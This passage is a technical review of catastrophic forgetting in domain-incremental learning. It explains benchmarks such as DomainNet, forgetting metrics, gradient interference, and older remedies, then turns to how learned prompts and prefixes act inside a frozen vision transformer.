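# Catastrophic forgetting in domain-incremental learning and the use of prompts to limit it

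## Learning one domain after another and measuring what is lost

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp drop in a neural network's performance on old data after it trains on new data. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to train networks on a sequence of datasets without that drop. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same and only the kind of input changes. For example, a network may learn to name objects in paintings, then photographs, then sketches. Each kind of input is a domain, with its own distribution of images.

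Since 2022, many methods for this problem have relied on prompts. A prompt here is a few learned vectors, rather than written instructions, that a network processes alongside an image as if they were extra pieces of it. These methods freeze the weights of a large pre-trained network and train only the prompts and a small output layer, so each new round of training has less to overwrite.

An alternative is to keep every image and retrain on the whole collection whenever new data arrives. In *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) thought engineers were unlikely to choose this because of the storage and repeated training it requires. In *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers*, Wang, Huang and Hong (2022) add data security and privacy as reasons not to keep old images. Much of the work on prompts is therefore replay-free, meaning the learner keeps no images from earlier domains.

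### The setting

*Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (Oh, Kong and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise bicycles from clipart, then doodles, then photographs. A clipart bicycle has clean outlines and flat colours, while a doodled one may be two wobbly circles joined by a few lines. The network sees no doodles while it trains on photographs, but afterwards it must still recognise a doodled bicycle without being told that the image is a doodle.

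The learner receives training sets $D_1, \dots, D_T$ one after another. Each $D_t$ is a sample from a distribution $P_t(x, y)$ over images $x$ and labels $y$. All domains have the same label set, but the input distribution $P_t(x)$ differs between domains. At stage $t$ the learner can train only on $D_t$. It may keep model parameters and feature statistics from earlier stages, such as the average of a domain's features, but no images. The boundaries between domains are known during training. Test images have no domain label, and after each stage the model must classify images from all domains so far.

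Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, classify incremental learning by whether the model is given the identity of the task or domain at test time and, if not, whether it must infer it. They call this identity the context. In task-incremental learning, the setting closest to domain-incremental learning, the model receives the context with the input. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not receive the context and does not need to infer it, because the possible answers are the same in every domain. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive at each stage, and the model must distinguish all of them, including classes that never appeared in the same training set.

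They ran the same methods in all three settings on handwritten digits, split into five pairs that the network learned one at a time. In the task-incremental setting, the network is given the pair and chooses between its two digits. In the domain-incremental setting, it is not given the pair and decides only whether the digit is the first or second member of its pair, so guessing scores 50%. In the class-incremental setting, it chooses among all ten digits. Elastic weight consolidation, in the middle row below, is an older method that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data.

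| Training method | Task-incremental (%) | Domain-incremental (%) | Class-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Training on all pairs at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A method that appears to solve forgetting in the left column barely helps in the other two. When task labels are available, forgetting can be avoided by training a separate network for each task and using the label to select the right one. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that domain-incremental learning offers no such guarantee. A method can still use separate components, but it must also predict which of them suits the image.

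A wrong guess does less harm here than in class-incremental learning, though. The parameters trained on clipart also have an output for "bicycle" and may well classify the doodle correctly, whereas parameters trained on cats and dogs can never output "cow". Wang and colleagues, who train a separate prompt for each domain, measured how much accuracy is lost by guessing the domain on five sources of fake images. Their best model averaged 92.7% with domain labels and 88.7% without them. About four fifths of that loss came from a single source, on which accuracy fell from 85.6% to 68.9%.

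### The network

The pre-trained network, or backbone, is usually a vision transformer (ViT). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts a learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure. The common ViT-Base model has twelve blocks and represents each token with 768 numbers.

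Each block has two steps. In the attention step, the block scores how well each token matches every token in the sequence, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix information from the whole sequence into that token. In the second step, a small two-layer network transforms each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. After the last block, the class token's vector is used as the image's features, which summarize the image. A head, which is a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. For 345 classes, the head has about 265,000 weights, compared with 86 million parameters in the backbone. The design does not fix the number of tokens, so a method can add a few more to the sequence.

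### The benchmarks

Four image collections supply most of the numbers in this literature.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images (approx.) | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 6 | 345 | 600,000 | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles, photographs, sketches |
| Office-Home | 4 | 65 | 15,500 | Art, clipart, product images, photographs |
| CDDB-Hard | 5 | 2 | 27,000 | The source of the fake images |
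| CORe50 | 11 | 50 | 165,000 | Background and lighting |

DomainNet is the largest and most varied of these datasets. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected five of its domains by typing queries such as "aeroplane painting" into image search engines. They then paid 20 annotators to remove images that didn't fit, which left about 423,500 of 1.2 million. The sixth domain consists of doodles by players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*, with 500 per class. The domains differ widely in difficulty. When Oh and colleagues trained separate parameters for each domain and tested them on that domain alone, they reached 87% accuracy on photographs and 46% on infographics.

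*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, a smaller collection of the same sort whose classes are everyday objects. *A Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Shahbazi, Hong, Van Gool and colleagues, 2022) includes a hard track, CDDB-Hard, with two classes, real and fake. Each domain brings fakes from a new source: GauGAN, BigGAN, WildDeepfake, WhichFaceIsReal and SAN. Random guessing scores 50% on CDDB-Hard, so accuracy in the fifties is close to chance.

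CORe50 has 50 household objects, such as mugs and remote controls. Lomonaco and Maltoni filmed an operator turning each one in his hand in eleven sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors. In their protocol, the model trains on eight of the sessions and is tested on the other three, so the score measures how well it generalizes to new surroundings and does not directly measure forgetting. Kong, Oh and Shin (2026), in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, instead treat all eleven sessions as domains and hold out test images from each, so accuracies under the two protocols are not comparable. CORe50 also causes less forgetting than DomainNet. Eight of the nine methods that Kong and colleagues compared forgot less than one percentage point on CORe50 but between 2 and 24 on DomainNet.

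### Three measures from one table

Measuring what is lost starts with a table of accuracies, where $a_{t,j}$ is the accuracy on test images of domain $j$ after the model has trained on domains 1 to $t$. Here is an invented example with three domains.

| After training on | Domain 1 (%) | Domain 2 (%) | Domain 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 90 | – | – |
| Domain 2 | 70 | 88 | – |
| Domain 3 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

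Final accuracy is the average of the bottom row:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

The average over the three domains here is (60 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 75. Every domain counts equally, no matter how few test images it has. In the split of CDDB-Hard that Oh and colleagues use, SAN accounts for only 33 of the 2,140 test images but a fifth of the score.

Average incremental accuracy takes the average of each row, $r_t$, and then averages the rows:

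$$r_t = \frac{a_{t,1} + \dots + a_{t,t}}{t}, \qquad \text{average incremental accuracy} = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_T}{T}$$

The rows average 90, 79 and 75, which gives 81.3. This measure reflects how well the model did after each domain, and it gives early domains extra weight because they appear in more rows. It is usually higher than final accuracy when a model forgets, but it can be lower if the later domains are easier. On Office-Home, CODA-Prompt, which trains one set of prompts on all domains in turn, has an average incremental accuracy of 84.5% and a final accuracy of 86.6% in Oh and colleagues' experiments. The two easiest domains come last in that benchmark, which raises the final accuracy.

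Forgetting compares each earlier domain's final accuracy with the best accuracy the model ever had on it:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j \le t \le T-1} a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Accuracy on domain 1 peaked at 90% and ended at 60%, a drop of 30 percentage points. Accuracy on domain 2 fell from 88% to 80%, a drop of 8 points. The average drop is 19 points. This average excludes the last domain because the model learned no other domain after it.

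The definition of forgetting as the drop from peak accuracy comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. An older measure, backward transfer, from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), starts from the accuracy right after the model learned the domain and has the opposite sign. The two measures give different losses when later training first raises accuracy on the domain. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages, so the loss is 0.3 from the peak and 0.2 from the start. The difference can be small in practice. The stage-by-stage accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for their best model on CDDB-Hard give a loss of about 0.7 points by either measure.

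Models that use prompts can still forget a lot. Oh and colleagues found that CODA-Prompt's accuracy on DomainNet averaged 71.3% on each domain right after learning it, but 50.6% after learning the last one. On doodles alone, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 21.2%.

Low forgetting is only good news if there was something to forget. Consider a second invented model.

| After training on | Domain 1 (%) | Domain 2 (%) | Domain 3 (%) |
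|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 50 | – | – |
| Domain 2 | 50 | 45 | – |
| Domain 3 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

One model has zero forgetting, but its final accuracy is 45%, 30 points below that of a model with 19 points of forgetting. Forgetting compares a model's accuracy with its own earlier accuracy, so a model that never learned much has little accuracy to lose.

Real methods can also combine low forgetting with low accuracy. Kong and colleagues tested GraphKeeper, a method from research on graph-structured data, on Office-Home and measured 0.6 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 22.6%. Their own method had 0.2 points of forgetting on the same benchmark and reached 87.8% accuracy. A ranking by forgetting alone would place the two methods close together despite the 65-point difference in accuracy.

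Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. They define it as $a^*_k - a_{k,k}$, where $a_{k,k}$ is the model's accuracy on task $k$ right after learning it and $a^*_k$ is the accuracy of a reference model trained on tasks 1 to $k$ together. If the reference model reached 85% on domain 3, the second model above would have an intransigence of 45 points there. Forgetting and intransigence tend to trade off, because the more tightly a method restricts changes to the model's parameters, the less the model forgets and the less it learns.

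### Joint training as a reference

The reference model in that formula is trained jointly, meaning on all the domains at once, with free access to every image. Only the sequence differs, so the gap between joint and sequential training is a natural estimate of how much performance is lost by learning the domains one after another. For the handwritten digits in the domain-incremental setting, that gap was 38.5 points (98.6% against 60.1%).

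Many papers call joint training an upper bound. Lomonaco and Maltoni avoided the term because a clever sequential method could in principle do better. The best model of Wang and colleagues did so on DomainNet, scoring 67.8% against 64.1% for its own jointly trained version. They suspect that joint training handles very large differences between domains badly, a problem that separate prompts avoid. On CDDB-Hard and CORe50, the jointly trained version scored three to four points higher.

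A joint model's accuracy also depends on which parameters it trains. Oh and colleagues use a joint linear probe, which fits only a linear head to the features of the frozen backbone. It scores 64.1% on DomainNet, and five of the thirteen sequential methods in their comparison beat it. On CDDB-Hard it scores 80.6%, against 92.9% for their own method, which also trains prompts and small layers inside the network. Because the sequential method could adjust more of the model, its twelve-point lead is little evidence that learning in sequence beats learning all the domains together. A fair reference would train the same kinds of parameters on all the domains at once.

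## Why training on a new domain damages the old ones

Joint and sequential training can use the same network, images and loss, but they differ in which images supply the gradient at each step. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and training repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch in joint training can mix clipart, doodles and photographs, while a batch at the photograph stage of sequential training contains only photographs. Störk (2026) describes the resulting update as "oblivious to past knowledge" in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*. Because the same weights also process doodles, a step that lowers the loss on photographs also changes the scores of doodles, and the loss on photographs is the same whether those scores get better or worse.

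### One training step

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's score for an image $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the trainable parameters. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new domain. For a small step, the score of an old image becomes approximately

$$f(x;\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx f(x;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

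Suppose the batch is a single new image $x'$ with target $y'$, and the loss is half the squared error. Then $g_{\text{new}} = (f(x') - y')\,\nabla f(x')$, and

$$\text{change in } f(x) \approx \eta\,\big(y' - f(x')\big)\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

A training step on a new image changes an old image's score in proportion to the learning rate, the remaining error on the new image, and the overlap between the two images' gradients. If the overlap is zero, the old score doesn't change. Overlap can help. For example, if clipart bicycles and photographed bicycles depend on the same weights in the same way, training on one improves recognition of the other. Overlap does harm when it moves an old score in the wrong direction, for instance when training on photographed bicycles also raises the "bicycle" score of a doodled pair of spectacles.

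The same expansion shows that the loss on the old domain changes by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses "interference" for steps that raise the old loss and "synergy" for steps that lower it. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the formula to single examples and concludes that the network is most likely to forget those whose gradients most strongly oppose the new gradients.

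*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tests this in trainable networks of resistors, using a second task that ranges from identical to the first to its exact reverse. Forgetting was absent when the tasks were identical and greatest when they were reversed and the gradients pointed in opposite directions. But the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic and not a complete theory. One reason for caution is that a well-trained network sits near the bottom of the old loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage from the first step. The damage builds up as training moves away from that point. Another reason is that common optimisers add momentum from earlier steps and rescale each parameter instead of following the raw gradient. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore measures interference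 from the step the optimiser actually takes.

### An example with two weights

Consider a model with two weights, whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. An output above 0.5 means "bicycle", and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). The old and new domains each have one image of a bicycle, with a target output of 1. The old image has features (1, 1), and the model scores it at exactly 1. The new image has features (0.5, −1.5), and the model scores it at −0.5.

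For a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so every step on the new image moves the weights along (0.5, −1.5). The overlap with the old image is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.5) = −1. It is negative, so raising the new score lowers the old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Steps on the new image | Weights | Score of new image | Score of old image |
|---|---|---|---|
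| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.28) | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| 4 | (0.71, −0.12) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 7 | (0.76, −0.28) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Many | (0.80, −0.40) | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The model ends up misclassifying the old bicycle, even though both images are labelled "bicycle" and it was trained on no other label. After four steps it classified both correctly, but the loss on the new image was still falling, so training continued, and without the old image there was no way to tell when to stop.

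The model was large enough to fit both images, since the weights (1.25, −0.25) score both at exactly 1. Joint training would reach these weights, but sequential training does not because it can only move the weights in the direction of the new image's features.

Störk gives an exact formula for the damage in models like this one, where the features are fixed and only a linear head learns. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights, the rise in the old domain's squared-error loss is

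$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{old}}\,\Delta$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the old domain's feature vectors. The formula assumes that the head fitted the old domain perfectly to begin with. Here $\Delta$ = (0.3, −0.9), which changes the old score by −0.6, so the loss rises by 0.18. Changes along directions that the old features don't use cost nothing. In the example, that direction is (1, −1), and moving along it from (0.5, 0.5) leads straight to (1.25, −0.25).

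Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which *A Step Towards Forgetting* reviews, uses this fact. It stores gradients of the old outputs and removes their directions from each new step. In the example, it would find the joint solution without keeping the old image's target. But in Störk's analysis, the free directions run out when the number of tasks times the number of feature directions each task occupies reaches the total number of features. When two domains use the same direction but need different weights along it, a single head cannot fit both.

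### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Psychologists ran into the problem while using neural networks as models of human memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiments. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

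In McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment, as in domain-incremental learning, the new material didn't contradict the old. Yet the network at first got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both the old and new sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates and freezing some of the connections, but none of these changes reduced the interference satisfactorily.

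They also simulated an experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network lost it abruptly. This is a harsher test than a change of domain, because the same syllable needs a different answer.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and fell, instead of steadily improving.

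French traces catastrophic forgetting to a network's single set of shared weights, which also lets the network generalize. He had earlier proposed making the internal representations of different inputs overlap less. This reduced forgetting, but related work found that sparser representations generalized less well.

His review also covers two later results relevant to modern networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, so a low score doesn't always mean that the information is gone. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared in highly structured domains if they first trained the network on a random sample from the domain, which suggests that a well pre-trained backbone might not forget much. But a pre-trained ViT did forget a lot on DomainNet when Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Dual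 Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, fine-tuned all its weights on one domain after another. Its final accuracy was only 38.8%, averaged over five domain orders.

### Changes in the features and changes in the head

Zhou and colleagues attribute forgetting in this setting to two kinds of overwriting, one in the features and one in the head. Write a class's score as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the image's features and $w$ is that class's weights in the head. If training changes both, the score of an old image changes by

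$$\Delta w\cdot\phi(x) \;+\; w\cdot\Delta\phi(x) \;+\; \Delta w\cdot\Delta\phi(x)$$

The first term is the damage from the two-weight example, where the head changes and the features stay fixed. Freezing the backbone does not prevent it. The second term is the damage from features that change while the head stays fixed, and the third appears only when both change.

An experiment in *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) isolates the second term. Li and Hoiem took a network trained to recognise scenes and fine-tuned it to identify bird species, using a separate head for the birds. The scene head stayed fixed and only the features beneath it changed, yet accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 percentage points.

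The new head's starting weights also affect how much the network forgets. Li and Hoiem took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted it to the same birds. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.0% to 42.5%, but only to 50.9% when they trained the new head alone before training the whole network. A likely reason is that a randomly initialised head makes large errors, which send large gradients into the shared features.

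Störk's formula assumes fixed features, so it covers only the first term. In deeper networks whose features also changed, its predictions correlated at only about 0.4 with the forgetting he measured. An exact version exists for these networks, but it requires averaging the curvature of the old loss along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Under squared error, any network that has fitted the old domain perfectly forgets nothing only if its outputs on that domain don't change.

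### Why some domains suffer more than others

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels, on the six DomainNet domains in turn and found that training order alone did not explain how much the model forgot of each domain. If forgetting depended only on the amount of later training, the model would always forget the earliest domains most. The result fits the account of interference above, in which the damage depends on how the new domain's gradients line up with what each old domain needs.

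They then built a method that tracks this change for every combination of domain and class, such as doodled bicycles. Its DINOv2 backbone is frozen, so only the features of a small encoder trained on top of it change. For each image, the method computes two weighted averages of the backbone's patch features. The first, called the target, gives more weight to the patches that the class token attends to most, which usually show the object. The second, called the context, gives more weight to the rest. Another small network, the predictor, learns to predict the encoded target from the encoded context.

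After each domain, the method stores the average context and average target for every class, but no images. Before the next domain begins, it fixes an anchor $a_c$ for each class $c$ by encoding a weighted average of that class's stored targets. During training it repeatedly runs the stored context of each earlier domain $s$ through the current encoder and predictor, which gives a vector $r_{s,c}$. Drift is the cosine distance between the two:

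$$\delta_{s,c} = 1 - \cos(r_{s,c},\, a_c)$$

A drift of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and a drift of 1 means they are at right angles. Drift is an indirect sign of forgetting because all domains share one anchor per class, so a domain that looks unlike the others can have a high drift even if the encoder hasn't changed.

The method adds a preservation loss that penalises drift, with extra weight on the pairs that have drifted furthest. By the end of training, the average drift on DomainNet was 0.42 with this loss and 0.73 without it. That reduction is expected, since the loss penalises drift, so the accuracy figures are the more informative test. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and shows the average of each domain's best accuracy, before any accuracy was lost.

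| Version, on DomainNet | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy (%) | Average peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.1 | 61.8 | 65.2 |
| Same weight for every pair | 8.6 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| No preservation loss | 14.5 | 58.2 | 70.3 |

Removing the preservation loss adds more than ten points of forgetting but lowers final accuracy by only 3.6 points, because the model also learns each domain about five points better without it.

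Equal weighting can do better than the middle row shows, because that row uses the overall strength of preservation loss that suited the full method. At a third of that strength, equal weighting reached 61.5% final accuracy, almost level with the full method, though with 9.9 points of forgetting. Weighting by drift therefore clearly reduces forgetting but improves final accuracy only slightly.

### Replay, weight penalties and old outputs

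The older remedies for interference keep information from the old domain and use it to change the training steps. The two-weight example shows what each can do. The settings for the last two rows are illustrative.

| Method | What it keeps | Score of old image | Score of new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nothing extra | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Replay | The old image and its label | 1.00 | 1.00 |
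| Elastic weight consolidation | The old weights and their importance | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Learning without forgetting | The old model's score for the new image | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Replay mixes stored old images into the new batches, so the old domain contributes to the gradient again. It works well even with few images. When Zhou and colleagues kept ten per class, final accuracy on DomainNet rose from 38.8% to 61.2%. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) tested methods on the five pairs of handwritten digits and found that only those using replay passed 90% in the domain-incremental setting. However, replay requires a store of old images that grows with every domain, and replay-free learning does not allow such a store.

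Elastic weight consolidation keeps no images. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that a large network has many settings that perform equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies close to the old one. They therefore tie each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more:

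$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

The importance $F_i$ of each weight comes from the squared gradients of the old model's log probabilities, and $\lambda$ scales the overall penalty for changing the weights. In the paper's tests, penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but left the model too little freedom to learn the new task.

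The method has to store each weight's old value and its importance, which adds 172 million numbers for ViT-Base. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, calculating the importance also takes an extra pass over the training data.

A more basic limitation is that the penalty rates the importance of each weight separately. In the example, both weights matter equally to the old image, so the penalty resists changes to both equally. But the old image's score depends only on their sum, so the model could raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing that score. The penalty discourages this change as much as a harmful one. The weights therefore still move only along the new image's features, and no value of $\lambda$ brings them to (1.25, −0.25).

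The importance estimates can also be too low. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to weights they had estimated to be irrelevant to playing an Atari game, the network played worse.

How well elastic weight consolidation works depends heavily on the data. When each new domain scrambled the pixels of the digits differently, the method learned many domains with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the early layers then used largely separate weights for different scramblings, which leaves less to overwrite. But van de Ven and colleagues found that the method barely improved on plain training for the pairs of ordinary digits. *Affect and Effect* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in recognising emotions from the brain activity of one person after another, where gradients from different people still conflicted under the method.

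Learning without forgetting constrains the network's outputs but not its weights. Before training on the new images, Li and Hoiem record the old model's predictions for them. The network then learns the new labels while staying close to those predictions. The method needs no old images, and training is only slightly slower than plain fine-tuning.

Learning without Forgetting protects the old domain only as far as the new images resemble the old ones. When Li and Hoiem trained a scene-recognition network on birds, the method cut the drop in scene accuracy from 8.4 points to 3.8, while joint training had a drop of 1.5. *Three scenarios for continual learning* reports that the method did not work on the scrambled digits, where the domains' pixels have nothing in common.

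Li and Hoiem's old and new tasks had different classes and separate heads, so the two goals applied to different outputs. Domain-incremental learning is harder when the domains share a head, because both goals then apply to the same output. If the old model takes a doodled bicycle for spectacles, the label pulls the score for "bicycle" up while the recorded prediction holds it down. In the two-weight example, giving both goals equal weight leaves the new bicycle at 0.25, still on the wrong side of the threshold.

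## What a prompt changes in a frozen network, and why that should prevent forgetting

Prompt-based methods freeze the pre-trained weights, whereas replay, weight penalties and recorded outputs leave the whole network trainable and try to correct its updates. The technique comes from language models, where it was originally meant to save storage. Full fine-tuning requires storing a separate copy of all the weights for each task, while one frozen model can serve all the tasks with a small add-on for each.

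### From written prompts to learned ones

A written prompt is text that a user puts in front of a language model's input, such as an instruction to summarize a table. The model looks up each word in a fixed table of vectors, so the user can only choose among existing vectors. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) found in preliminary tests that such instructions failed with two language models, GPT-2 and BART. They instead used gradient descent to train a few vectors directly, called a prefix, which they added at every layer of the frozen model. Their method trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and did about as well at describing tables in words, though somewhat worse at summarizing news articles.

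A simpler version soon followed, in which only the input layer receives trained vectors. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, write the model's task as

$$\Pr_{\theta;\,\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $X$ is the input text, $Y$ the output and $[P; X]$ the input with the prompt $P$ in front. Training changes the prompt's parameters $\theta_P$ and leaves the model's parameters $\theta$ alone. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a five-token prompt has 20,480 numbers.

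Learned prompts are hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues initialized a prompt with the class names, those names were usually still the words nearest to the vectors after training, but they found little else they could interpret. An image model has no words to compare the vectors with.

Lester and colleagues also found that prompts matched full fine-tuning only in the largest models. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested prompts in a much smaller model, a frozen ViT-Base with 86 million parameters. Prompts in every block beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 image classification tasks, while prompts at the input alone did so on 9. Nineteen of the tasks had only 1,000 training images each, which favours methods with few trainable parameters, but prompts in every block kept their lead on the larger datasets too. Each task had its own prompt and head, so the experiment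 measured how well prompts learn a task but could not measure forgetting.

### Prompts inside a vision transformer

A prompt acts through the attention step. From each token $h_i$, a block computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by multiplying the token by three frozen matrices. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much weight the first gives to the second:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

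Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. ViT-Base does this calculation in twelve parallel heads per block, each with queries, keys and values of length 64, and combines the results. These attention heads are separate from the classification head at the end of the network.

There are two common ways to add a prompt $p$ to the tokens $h$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DualPrompt*, write them as follows, where the three arguments supply the queries, keys and values:

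$$\text{prompt in the sequence:}\quad \text{Attention}([p;h],\,[p;h],\,[p;h])$$

$$\text{prefix:}\quad \text{Attention}(h,\,[p_K;h],\,[p_V;h])$$

In the first form, the prompt vectors join the sequence as tokens, each with its own query and output. Eight of them lengthen the sequence from 197 tokens to 205. In the second, or prefix, form, half of the prompt vectors supply extra keys and the other half extra values. The image tokens can attend to these, but the output still has 197 tokens. In DualPrompt's class-incremental tests on 200 classes in mixed artistic styles, the prefix form reached 68.1% accuracy with 4.7 points of forgetting, while the first form reached 65.0% with 6.8 points.

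Jia and colleagues use the sequence form and distinguish shallow from deep prompts. Let $B_i$ be block $i$, $c$ the class token, $E$ the patch tokens and $P$ the trained prompt vectors:

$$\text{shallow:}\quad [c_i, Z_i, E_i] = B_i([c_{i-1}, Z_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]), \qquad Z_0 = P$$

$$\text{deep:}\quad [c_i, \_, E_i] = B_i([c_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, E_{i-1}])$$

A shallow prompt enters the network once, and the blocks then transform it along with the image tokens. With deep prompts, the network discards the outputs at the prompt positions after each block and inserts new trained vectors before the next. A deep prompt therefore affects the image tokens only through its keys and values, just as a prefix does. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) also describes methods in which a small network generates a new prompt for each image.

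During training, the gradient of the loss passes back through the classification head and the frozen blocks to the prompt, but the optimiser updates only the prompt and the head. Training so few parameters saves less time than one might expect from their number. In Li and Liang's experiments, one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with a prefix and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning.

### What a prefix cannot change

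A prefix adds something new to the average but leaves the matrices that compare tokens as they were. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved what follows from this. Add one prefix vector with key $k_p$ and value $v_p$, and let $a_i$ be the share of its attention that token $i$ now gives to the prefix. In the formula for $A_{ij}$, the numerator stays the same and the denominator gains one term, so every old weight shrinks by the same factor:

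$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad o'_i = (1-a_i)\,o_i + a_i\,v_p$$

Suppose the class token gives attention weights of 0.6 to a bicycle's wheel, 0.3 to its frame and 0.1 to the sky. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The wheel still gets twice as much attention as the frame, and no prefix in that block can reverse their order. The prefix can only pull the output towards $v_p$, which is the same vector for every image. The image only affects how strong the pull is, through $a_i$.

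With several prefix vectors, a prompt can add several directions. An eight-token prompt in prefix form has four values, so it gives each attention head at most four new directions in a 64-dimensional space. Petrov and colleagues found that language models used less than this available range, because the split of attention among the prefix vectors hardly varied with the input. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had already derived the same weighted average to show how closely prefixes resemble adapters, which are small trainable layers inside the network.

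The result holds for any pre-trained weights, with or without the rule in many language models that a token may attend only to earlier ones, so it covers ViTs. It assumes that the image tokens entering the block are the same with and without the prefix, which is certain only in the first block that has a prefix.

Whether a prompt shifts the other tokens in a fixed direction also depends on the form of the prompt. In a ViT, a shallow prompt token attends to the image, so from the second block onwards it carries information about that image and can shift the other tokens differently for each image. Petrov and colleagues make a similar exception for language models when the trained vectors come after the text and enter only at the input layer. The relative attention weights among the image tokens still depend only on their own queries and keys.

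### What later blocks can do

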